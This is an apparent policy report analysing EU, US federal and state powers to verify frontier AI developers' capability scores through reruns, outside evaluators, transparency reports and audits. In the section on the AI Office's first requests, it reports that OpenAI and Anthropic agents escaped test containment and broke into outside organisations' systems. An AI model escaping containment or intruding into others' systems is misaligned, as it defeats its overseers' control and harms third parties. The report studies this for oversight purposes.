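The Commission can appoint outside experts through an open call, a standing list, public procurement or direct selection from the scientific panel. It must consider an expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate appointments, because the people with the most experience of testing frontier models often gained it by working with developers. Marius Hobbhahn, for instance, sits on the panel and co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify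 an expert, and a provider can object to an appointment but can't veto it.

### Could the AI Office rerun the 34-of-100 test?

EU officials probably have the legal power to rerun a developer's hacking tests, but they would have to combine two powers. The access rules cover elements of the model, which don't include the hacking tasks, so officials would have to request the tasks and scoring code as information under Article 91. They would have a good case, because Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation, and nobody can properly judge whether an evaluation meets that standard without seeing how the developer arrived at its score.

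| What a rerun needs | Power | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 tasks | Article 91 | The developer may argue that a sample is enough |
| Scoring code, prompts and tools | Article 91, and perhaps "source code" under Article 92 | The developer may have changed them since the test |
| The released version of the model | Article 92 | The AI Office must have one of the two grounds for an evaluation |
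| The version tested six weeks earlier | Article 92 | The developer may have deleted it, or may call it research |
| Enough computing | Article 92, with a minimum capacity | The Regulation doesn't settle who pays |

Trade secrets would be a weak reason to withhold the tasks, since Article 78 already requires officials to keep such secrets confidential. A missing checkpoint is a more serious problem, because the developer cannot provide a version it has deleted, even if ordered to.

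Transcripts can also sometimes be more useful to the AI Office than a rerun. If the scoring code wrongly failed 20 correct solutions, a rerun would produce a score of 34 again. The AI Office should request the transcripts of the 66 failures, which would let it correct the score to 54 without running the model. The first ground requires it to ask for information before access, which works well in this case.

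If the developer elicited the model's abilities poorly, officials would need to run a new test. Article 92 doesn't restrict them to the developer's tasks or methods, so they could give the model a debugger, allow it more time or fine-tune it.

A score of 55 on the released version wouldn't in itself be illegal, because the developer, not the law, set the threshold of 50. It would be evidence that the developer hadn't evaluated the model properly or, if it was a Signatory, hadn't followed its own framework. It might also raise enough concern for the Commission to require stronger safeguards under Article 93.

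Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Formal steps such as a request for access restart that period, up to a total of ten years. The provider may well have deleted its transcripts by then, so officials who suspect a wrong score should ask for them early.

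The Regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation, and it restricts the disclosure of business secrets. The AI Office could therefore reproduce a developer's score, or find it wrong, without the public hearing about it.

### The first requests and the research exemption

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. In an October speech, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

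The first potential cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents escaped from tests during the summer and broke into the systems of outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports from Euronews that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The scientific panel contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every time a model had breached containment and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security.

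The Commission had not opened a formal case by 6 December 2026. Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the Commission was preparing proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. But *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore not yet used Article 92 to demand access to either company's models over these incidents. If it finds the replies insufficient, it will have met the first ground for demanding access.

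These cases concern containment rather than capability scores, but they could settle a legal question that affects both. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers argue that the exemption covers the summer's incidents because they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

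If the lawyers are right, the AI Office would struggle to order a test of an unreleased model. In the 34-of-100 example, it could require a test of the released version, but the developer might claim that the version from six weeks earlier was exempt. That claim would be weak, because the developer had used the earlier version's score to justify the release.

The Implementing Regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before opening a case, including stopping a model from reaching the market, if it finds an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage. A developer might challenge such an order in court. The Regulation is based on two articles of the Act that let the Commission set procedures for evaluations and fines, and keeping a product off the market arguably goes beyond procedure.

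### Staff, contractors and computing

The unit responsible for these powers had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 more contract posts on the enforcement team over 2027, if the budget allows. A few people could probably rerun one automated test in a month if the developer supplied working code. The unit couldn't do that for every risk each time a large developer released a model, so it will have to choose which scores to check.

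The AI Office has some practical experience with testing. It and two other members of an international network of AI safety institutes ran the cybersecurity tests of AI agents in a joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who sits on the panel, to advise it on model testing and other scientific work.

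Contractors will do much of the technical work. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender in six lots, five of which each cover one type of risk: weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, calls for new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission", so developers shouldn't be able to train their models on the questions.

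The weapons contract went to a group led by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes plans for threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models over three years. Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, leads the work on sociotechnical risks until the end of 2028 and will run evaluations "as required". These contractors are mainly building the Commission's own tests, which suggests the Commission expects to run new tests more often than it repeats developers' tests.

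The tender's budget is small. If split equally, it would provide about €1.5 million per lot, or €500,000 a year. That would easily cover 500 basic runs at the illustrative prices used earlier, but testing a single model for one risk with strong elicitation could take most of a year's budget. The Regulation forbids "technical or other constraints that materially impede" an evaluation, so the Commission could argue that a large computing bill is such a constraint and that the developer should pay it.

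Officials can also ask developers for access without using Article 92. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but access to one of them took months of negotiation, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. An Article 92 request would at least have come with a deadline, but using one against an American company could cause political problems because the US increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade issue.

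### What US officials can test

The California, New York and Illinois laws entitle officials to reports about models but give them no power to test the models. An Attorney General who sued a developer might obtain transcripts, or conceivably access to a model, through the courts. That would happen long after release, and only if the state already had grounds to sue.

Federal officials may see models earlier under a voluntary framework that an executive order called for in June 2026. Developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Thirty calendar days is about 21 business days, close to the EU Code's example of 20 for outside evaluators, but "up to 30 days" would also cover access given only a week before release.

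The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but developers may not feel free to refuse. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

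The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials receive a helpful-only version of the model, the developer's tasks or its scoring code, or what happens if officials get a higher score than the developer did. The tests may have something in common with Europe's, because SecureBio, a partner in the FAR.AI group, also has a contract to develop biological evaluations for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026).

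## California and New York: reporting whether outsiders were involved

State officials in the US have no power to test a frontier model, so they depend, like the public, on what its developer publishes. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish two things about outside evaluators, quoted here from AGORA's copy of the act:

- The frontier AI framework must describe how the developer approaches "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and to check its safeguards.
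- The transparency report on a new or substantially modified model must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

The framework covers the company's general policy. The report covers one model, and the developer may include it in a system card.

### What the two duties leave out

A developer can satisfy the framework duty by writing that it doesn't use third parties because its own staff know the model best. The act doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators, gives evaluators no right of access and sets no minimum time for testing. Legislators knew this when they voted. *SB 53* (2025), the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, said that the bill prescribed no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

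SB 53 doesn't define "third party" or "third-party evaluator", whereas the EU Code requires evaluators to be independent. In California, a security company that earned 80% of its income from the developer would therefore count as a third party. "Involved" is equally vague, so an expert who read a draft of the developer's results but never used the model was arguably involved in the assessment.

The state can enforce a developer's promise of outside testing, but the developer can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could apparently drop the promise, release a model that no outsider had tested, and explain the change afterward. It would still have to disclose in its transparency report, when it released the model, that no outsiders were involved.

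New York's RAISE Act, unlike California's law, requires developers' frameworks to cover the use of third parties "in detail", so a sentence such as "we may consult outside experts" might be enough in California but not in New York. Morrison Foerster nevertheless describes the frameworks and reports that the two states require as identical. The words "in detail" don't apply to the transparency report, so New Yorkers will learn no more than Californians about who tested a particular model.

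### False statements and redactions

SB 53 bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A claim about outside testing probably counts as a statement about managing risk, so a company that lied about having an outside evaluator would break the law even if its framework had not promised outside testing.

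The ban doesn't cover a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. In July 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups asked for a narrower ban that covered only intentional or reckless statements. Under the final wording, a company can still be liable for a careless claim that it honestly believed.

The exception probably protects a developer from a penalty for reporting a wrong score by mistake, if it took reasonable care over the test. For example, a developer might report that its model solved 34 of 100 hacking tasks, not knowing that broken scoring code had failed 20 correct solutions. That would be a false statement about a dangerous capability. The ban therefore deters developers from lying about scores, but does much less to get honest mistakes corrected.

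Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A confidentiality agreement with an evaluator isn't one of the listed grounds, so a developer could redact information covered by one only if a listed ground also applied.

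Nobody routinely checks these redactions. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* points out that the act gives the state no authority to review them. The bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have let the Attorney General see unredacted plans. An Attorney General who sued could presumably still ask a court for the full text.

The redaction rules may rarely apply to outside evaluations, because a developer only has to publish a summary, and leaving something out of a summary isn't a redaction. The developer can omit the evaluator's name, the length of the test and the kind of access without giving a reason.

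### Three reports

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework only to "consult external experts where appropriate". Its own test gave the score of 34, below its threshold of 50 for stronger safeguards. In its transparency report, the developer could describe the role of outsiders in any of the following ways.

#### "No third-party evaluators were involved"

A developer's statement that no outside evaluators were involved complies with SB 53 if it is true. It gives the extent of their involvement, which was zero, and it breaks no promise, because the developer can say that it didn't think outside experts were appropriate this time. The bill's floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), supports this reading, describing the duty as reporting "whether the developer used third-parties". If the developer has signed the EU Code, it would still have to justify the lack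 of an evaluator to the AI Office.

#### A weekend described as "external testing"

Suppose a developer gives two consultants an ordinary account on Friday evening. The model has its usual safeguards on and refuses many of their requests. On Monday the developer writes, "The model underwent external testing for cyber risk before release."

That statement is true, but it may not comply. "Extent" normally means how much, and readers learn only that some testing took place. The developer could reasonably argue, though, that an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required it to disclose the "time and extent" of outsiders' access before release, and legislators removed that requirement. A court might well infer that they didn't mean to require the number of days.

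The ban on misleading statements is a bigger problem for the developer. The sentence may be harmless in a list of things the developer did, but if it comes straight after the score of 34, as a reason to believe the score, readers will assume that outsiders had a real chance to find a higher one. The good-faith exception wouldn't help much, because the developer knew how little access it had given. It could remove most of the risk by adding "over one weekend, through the public interface".

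#### A month of deep access in one line

An evaluator spends four weeks with a helpful-only version of a model, fine-tunes it and runs its own tasks. The developer writes, "A third-party evaluator tested the model for cyber risk before release."

This probably complies. It understates the work, so it is unlikely to make anyone think the model is safer than it is. As in the weekend case, it is doubtful whether it summarises the "extent", but an Attorney General would have little reason to sue over it.

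A developer could report outside involvement in the same words whether it paid for a month of serious testing or lent an evaluator an account for a weekend. A reader who sees those words in two companies' reports can't tell which model an outsider examined properly, and the developer that paid for the testing gets no more credit than the other.

The answer changes if the evaluator's own tasks produced a score of 58 and the developer left that out. SB 53 requires a summary of the results of assessments conducted under the framework, and the developer might argue that the outside test wasn't one of them. Even so, publishing its own score of 34 alongside a mention of the evaluator would suggest that the evaluator had found nothing worrying. That looks materially misleading and would be hard to defend as reasonable.

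| Report | Does it summarise the extent? | Is it misleading? | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No third-party evaluators were involved" | Yes | No, if true | Yes, unless the framework promised outside testing |
| A weekend called "external testing" | Doubtful | Yes, if offered as support for the low score | Doubtful |
| A month of deep access in one line | Doubtful | No, unless it hides a worse result | Probably |

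### What the July 2025 draft asked for

The draft of SB 53 that came before the Assembly in July 2025 would have distinguished a weekend of access from a month of access. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's longer July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), includes the draft's text.

| Subject | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | The degree to which outsiders could reproduce the developer's assessments | Not mentioned |
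| Plans for using outsiders | The extent to which the developer will use them, and how, "in specific detail" | How the developer approaches using them |
| Access before release | Its time and extent | Not mentioned |
| Independence | Whether the third party was independent | Not mentioned |
| Restrictions | Any limits on the assessment, or on what the third party could tell the public or officials | Not mentioned |
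| Warnings to the state | No contract could stop an evaluator from reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation to the Attorney General | Protection for certain employees only |

The line on reproducibility would have required each large developer to say publicly whether outsiders could reproduce its test results. It wouldn't have let anyone rerun a test, and a developer could have answered that outsiders could reproduce none of its results. But a company that admitted its scores couldn't be checked would have invited questions about them.

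The draft's protection for evaluators would have mattered in the weekend case, because the consultants are the people most likely to know that "external testing" exaggerates what they did. Under the draft, their contract couldn't have stopped them from telling the Attorney General. But the enacted law's whistleblower provisions exclude contractors, and New York's act has none, according to Morrison Foerster.

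Trade groups objected to how specific the draft was. The Chamber of Commerce argued that whether a capability finding is reproducible may depend on the model, and that developers should be free to adapt their methods. It also warned that detailed disclosures help attackers, and compared publishing cybersecurity practices to a bank posting a plan of its security cameras online. That concern is fair for details of how a company guards its weights, but it is a weak argument against publishing how many days an evaluator had with a model.

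### How the audits disappeared

California has twice considered requiring audits of frontier developers. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire an outside auditor to assess their compliance with the bill. In his veto message, as quoted in the July analysis, Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest models and applied strict standards even to their basic functions.

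The Assembly committee put audits back into the bill in July 2025, with the agreement of its author, Senator Scott Wiener. From 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially followed its safety protocol and which parts of the protocol were too vague to judge. It could easily have flagged a promise to consult experts "where appropriate" as too vague. The auditor would have had access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit and would have sent a high-level summary to the Attorney General within 30 days.

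The committee accepted that few firms were ready to do this kind of audit, so it delayed the start to 2030. It also argued that a legal requirement would help create a market for these audits.

These audits would have tested compliance, so they might not have caught a wrong capability score. An auditor would have checked whether the developer ran its 100 hacking tasks as promised. The auditor could probably have obtained the transcripts, but would have had no duty to look for correct answers that the scoring code had marked wrong.

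The clause was gone by 5 September 2025, less than two months after it was added, along with the disclosures about evaluators' access. The committee's September analysis lists the omission of audits first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. The office couldn't say who had asked for which edit. When Wiener summarised the amendments at the hearing on 11 September, he called the bill "very light touch" and didn't mention the audits, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

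At the same hearing, Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the amendments brought it closer to the recommendations of the governor's expert working group. But the working group had called third-party risk assessment "essential", and the amendments moved the bill further from that position.

#### New York's missing audit

Accounts differ on when the audit requirement was removed from the RAISE Act. The July committee analysis described independent audits as arguably the most significant difference between the New York bill and SB 53, but it cited an earlier print, A6453-A. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026) records that Governor Hochul signed the B print in December 2025.

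The clause was therefore probably removed before she signed, not by the March 2026 amendment. Morrison Foerster's account of that amendment doesn't mention an audit. In November 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also listed Illinois and Michigan, but not New York, as states with audit bills.

The amendment removed other safeguards from New York's law. The earlier act required developers to have reasonable protections and not to release models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. It also let state officials see most redacted material. Morrison Foerster's summary of the amended law mentions none of these.

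### What New York could add by rule

Unlike California, New York has a new office, in its Department of Financial Services, that can make rules to implement the act. Morrison Foerster says the office may impose additional reporting or publication requirements to promote safety and transparency.

The office could revive much of California's July draft this way. A useful rule would make developers state, for each outside evaluator:

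- the model version, and the days of access before release
- whether the evaluator had a helpful-only version, fine-tuning, or the developer's own tasks and scoring code
- whether the developer could edit or block the evaluator's findings

That would take a developer perhaps an hour to write, and it would show readers whether outside evaluators had access for a weekend or a month. Californians would benefit too, because companies publish these reports online.

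The office probably couldn't order a developer to give an evaluator access, because a test is neither a report nor a publication, and the act contains no duty to test that a rule could implement. The office might be able to require developers to publish any evaluator's report they receive, but findings given by phone wouldn't be covered, as with the EU Code. Developers could also argue in court that lawmakers deliberately matched California's wording and that a rule can't override that choice.

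### The case for disclosure first

The phrase defenders of SB 53 use most, "trust but verify", comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, led the work.

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published a fuller defence, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). It starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It relies on companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and it lets government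 bodies verify their claims.

Anthropic, the only large developer that publicly supported the bill, gave a more commercial reason. In a letter quoted in the floor analysis, it argued that developers of powerful models could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A legal duty to disclose reduces that pressure. This is probably the act's clearest benefit for outside testing, because a company that stops using evaluators now has to disclose that.

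The evidence dilemma is a good argument against making audits compulsory before anyone knows how to do them well, but a poor one for dropping the disclosures. Asking how long evaluators had and what access they were given can't commit anyone to a bad method, and the answers are the sort of evidence later lawmakers would need.

California does little to verify what developers report. Its officials receive incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, and the Attorney General can sue, but nobody in the state government is responsible for checking capability scores.

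The California report recommended more than this. In passages that the July analysis quotes, it warned that transparency can reveal only what developers know, and that developers can't fully understand the risks alone. It argued that outside evaluators are more numerous, have more varied backgrounds and are free from commercial ties. It also argued that companies would benefit, because verified disclosure could reduce their liability and reward the careful ones. SB 53 implements the report's advice on disclosure but leaves out most of its advice on outside assessment.

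Singer and colleagues seem to accept that the work is unfinished. They advise California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and they want a robust verification system to develop alongside the evidence. They also expect many governments to want confidence that a model has been appropriately tested for safety before allowing its release. One line about third-party involvement can't provide that confidence. Their support for the general approach is not independent, since Cuéllar helped write both reports and now works at Anthropic.

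### The critics

The main criticism came two months after the act passed, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The paper calls the law a good first step but lists gaps, two of which concern outside evaluation.

One problem is that the law holds companies to their commitments but provides no systematic way to check whether they have kept them. Enforcement will therefore depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, and the group expects it only in "fairly egregious cases". The record so far is consistent with this. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began with a watchdog group, and California's suit against OpenAI followed security incidents that had already made the news. A misleading line about a weekend of testing would probably go unnoticed.

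The laws also set no minimum standard for what a company must do. A company can write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks them unimportant, or abandon a commitment by publishing a new policy. Defenders can reply that admitting to doing nothing would embarrass any large developer. That may be enough to make developers promise to assess risks, but it is less likely to make them commit to outside testing, because saying they use it "where appropriate" sounds respectable.

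Some of the group's criticism applies only to a federal version, such as its worry that Congress would take years to update the law. California can amend its own law every session, so it could restore the lost disclosures quite quickly if the first reports are uninformative.

Compliance audits would answer only part of this criticism. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that checking only whether a developer followed its framework doesn't establish that its results are accurate. It also calls for "capability replication", meaning independent checks that the results are accurate and not cherry-picked or gamed. To check the score of 34 this way, an evaluator would need the model, the tasks and the scoring code, and neither state requires a developer to share any of them.

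## Compliance audits in Illinois and California's rules for auditors

Of the three states, only Illinois requires large frontier developers to have an outsider come in and check what they have published. Under Section 10(d) of its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. California and New York dropped audit clauses from their frontier laws. California passed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

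### What the Illinois auditor examines

Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the audit covers compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. That section sets rules on the frontier AI framework, the transparency report, regular summaries of risks from internal use, and redaction, and it bans misleading statements. The auditor doesn't have to look at incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections. The law firm Cooley describes a broader audit of compliance with the whole Act, while another firm, Wilson Sonsini, mentions only the framework requirements.

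Several of these duties apply to capability scores. Suppose again that a developer reports that its model solved 34 of 100 hacking tasks, against a threshold of 50 for stronger safeguards. The auditor has to check whether the developer ran the tests it promised in its framework and applied the safeguards the framework requires for that score. If the transparency report mentioned "external testing", the auditor could ask for the contract and access logs, and might find that the testers were two consultants who had an ordinary account for a weekend.

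The auditor can also check redactions, because it sees the unredacted text. Section 10 allows redactions only on the same grounds as SB 53, but California does not assign anyone to check them.

The audit's weakness is that it measures a company mostly against the company's own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes in *Show Your Work* (2026). If a framework promises only "appropriate tests of hacking ability", almost any test will satisfy it.

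Compliance is harder to judge when the scoring code is faulty. If the code wrongly failed 20 correct solutions, a model that can solve 54 tasks would score 34 and get only ordinary safeguards. The good-faith exception probably protects the developer from a charge of misleading the public. But if its framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that "can solve" 50 tasks, the developer has unknowingly departed from the framework, and the auditor should report that. If the framework refers to a model that "scores 50 in our evaluation", the developer arguably followed it. In either case, the auditor will find the error only if someone on the team reads the transcripts.

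### Who can be the auditor

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that had hired two such specialists for an earlier job could qualify. The Act doesn't require the auditor to hold a licence.

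Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but may not tie any payment to the results. The EU Code is stricter, because it also excludes evaluators that depend on the developer for their operations or management. An auditor that earned 80% of its income from one developer would probably pass the Act's test, because "financial interest" usually refers to something like shares or loans, and the Act expressly allows fees. The Act also doesn't limit how many years in a row a developer can use the same firm, or stop an auditor's staff from joining the developer afterward.

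### Access to materials, and the developer's restrictions

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. It may impose security protocols to protect its trade secrets, confidential business information and cybersecurity, as well as public safety and national security. For example, the Act lets it require the auditor to keep materials confidential and read them on its premises, and restrict note-taking and the copying, keeping or removal of materials.

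An auditor could still do useful work under these conditions. At half an hour per transcript, one person could read the transcripts of all 66 failed hacking tasks in the developer's office in 33 hours, less than a working week. Without copies, the auditor would have to ask to run its own scoring script on one of the developer's machines. A complete ban on notes would be much worse, because nobody can compare 66 long transcripts from memory.

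If the restrictions made the audit impossible, they would conflict with the duty to give access. The Attorney General could then argue that the developer hadn't obtained the audit the Act requires, and seek up to $1 million for a first violation. The Act gives the auditor no power of its own to enforce access. It also has no express exception to confidentiality for an auditor who wants to warn the Attorney General about something urgent.

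### What the report contains and who reads it

The auditor's report must have seven parts. The right-hand column shows what each could tell a reader who doubts the score of 34.

| Required content | What it could reveal about the score |
|---|---|
| Whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10 | Whether it ran the promised tests and applied the matching safeguards |
| Any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations | That it tested a version from six weeks before release, if its framework promised to test the final one |
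| A detailed assessment of internal controls, including the senior staff responsible | Whether anyone checks the scoring code before managers rely on a score |
| A list of the people involved in the audit | Whether the team included anyone who could follow a hacking transcript |
| The auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts | Whether the auditor had a reason to be lenient |
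| The audit's methodology and the nature of the information reviewed | Whether the auditor read the transcripts or only the developer's summary |
| The lead auditor's signature, certifying the results | Who answers for the conclusions |

The part on methodology is probably the most useful to outsiders. A clean report is weak evidence of compliance if the auditor only reviewed policies and interviewed managers, but much stronger evidence if the auditor rescored every transcript.

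Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a copy "with appropriate redactions", and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the same redactions apply under the Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. Under the EU Code, by contrast, the AI Office receives a Model Report with only the redactions that national security law requires.

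The Illinois Act exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators did foresee that officials might sometimes hold the full text. A developer might hand these documents over voluntarily, or the Attorney General might obtain them in a lawsuit. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The following year's auditor could also read it and judge whether the redactions were necessary.

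Developers have reasons to keep damaging details out of these reports. Cooley warns its clients that an audit report may guide regulators and become evidence in litigation, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege in the audit. But the Act doesn't allow redactions on the grounds of embarrassment or legal risk, and a developer would struggle to present an auditor's finding about a missed test as a trade secret.

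From January 2027, a year before the audits start, Illinois will also require the summaries in a large developer's transparency report to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". A researcher could collect these files from every large developer, compare results across versions and notice if a company changed a figure after publication. But the Act doesn't require the files to include the tasks, transcripts or scoring code behind the summaries, so a researcher could check whether a developer had reported a score consistently, but not whether the score was correct.

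### Could an auditor demand to run the model?

The Act neither grants nor rules out a right to run the model. An auditor who wanted to insist on it would have to establish four premises:

1. The auditor must determine whether the developer followed its own framework and avoided misleading statements about risk.
2. For this developer, the answer depends on whether a capability score is right.
3. The auditor can't tell whether the score is right without running the model.
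4. The model counts as "materials".

The premise about the auditor's task is well supported, because Section 10 requires a large developer to "comply with" its framework and bans misleading statements.

Whether the score has to be right depends mostly on how the developer wrote its framework. If the framework promises stronger safeguards for any model that can solve 50 tasks, the model's true score is relevant. The ban on misleading statements does less to require a correct score, because it has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. To apply that exception, the auditor has to decide whether the developer took proper care, which is usually clear from how the developer ran and checked its tests.

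The third premise is often false, because the records alone can reveal a broken scorer or a test of the wrong version. Weak elicitation is the exception. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test a model at least as hard as a well-equipped criminal would, but gives the model only one short attempt at each task and no debugger. The records would show that the effort was poor, but if the developer claimed that more effort would have made no difference, only a new run could settle the question.

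The fourth premise has the least support in the text. The Act always calls the model a "frontier model". It uses "materials" for things that a developer publishes, redacts and copies, and that an auditor reads and takes notes on. The auditor's report must describe the "information reviewed", not the tests performed. Courts often interpret a general word by the words around it, and here those words suggest that "materials" means documents and records. The auditor could reply that the Act's list of materials is expressly not exhaustive, and that a model's weights are files that someone can copy or remove like any others.

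Two other clauses help the auditor slightly. Under one, letting an auditor evaluate an unreleased model doesn't count as deploying it, which removes an obstacle to access but doesn't give auditors a right to it. The other lets developers follow a federal standard instead, and the equivalent audits it calls for must cover the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks". This suggests that legislators expected their own auditors to examine the risk assessment, including its tests, and not just check whether the developer had published the right documents. But the same clause mentions audits of incident reporting, which Section 10(d) doesn't cover, so the drafters may not have been describing their own audit carefully.

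The audit happens once a year and is not tied to any model's release. An auditor might start work in November 2028 on a model that was released in February and has since been replaced. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until 2029. If legislators had wanted outsiders to test models, they would more likely have required the test before release, when the results could still change the developer's decision.

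The auditor's best argument for access to the model rests on its own obligations, not on the developer's framework. The developer must provide whatever is reasonably necessary for the auditor to meet those obligations, which include following best practices. If competent auditors in 2028 routinely rerun some of a company's evaluations, an auditor could say that it needs the model to do the job the Act describes. It would still have to show that "materials" includes access to the model. The argument would fail today because hardly anyone audits frontier developers this way, but it could become much stronger within a few years without any change to the Act.

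For now, a developer that refused would probably win the argument. The table shows how the same reasoning applies to all four ways of checking a score.

| Check | Could an Illinois auditor insist on it? |
|---|---|
| Document review | Yes, with unredacted documents |
| Re-analysis of records | Probably, if the framework makes the score matter; the developer can require the work to happen on its premises |
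| Reproduction | Probably not, although the auditor has a good claim to the tasks and scoring code |
| Fresh test | Very unlikely, because the developer promised to run its own tests, not the auditor's |

An auditor who thinks a rerun is necessary but can't get one should say so in the methodology section and decline to certify that part of the developer's compliance. The developer would find that awkward, but it can choose a different auditor the next year.

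### California's two laws on auditors

Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405 on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The bills' requirements apply to auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) calls them "new audit requirements", which could mislead readers into thinking that developers now need an audit.

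SB 813 creates a category of auditors called "independent verification organizations", which the state has recognised as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems and models. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set out how to apply, what qualifies an organisation and when it can lose its status. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. They may charge the companies they assess market rates, but not fees that depend on the result, and they must be independent of those companies in operations and management.

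Each organisation reports every year to the agency and the legislature on its standards, methods and funding, but it doesn't have to report what it found at any company. The law states that nobody has to hire one of these organisations to develop or release a model. It gives companies a modest incentive to do so, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

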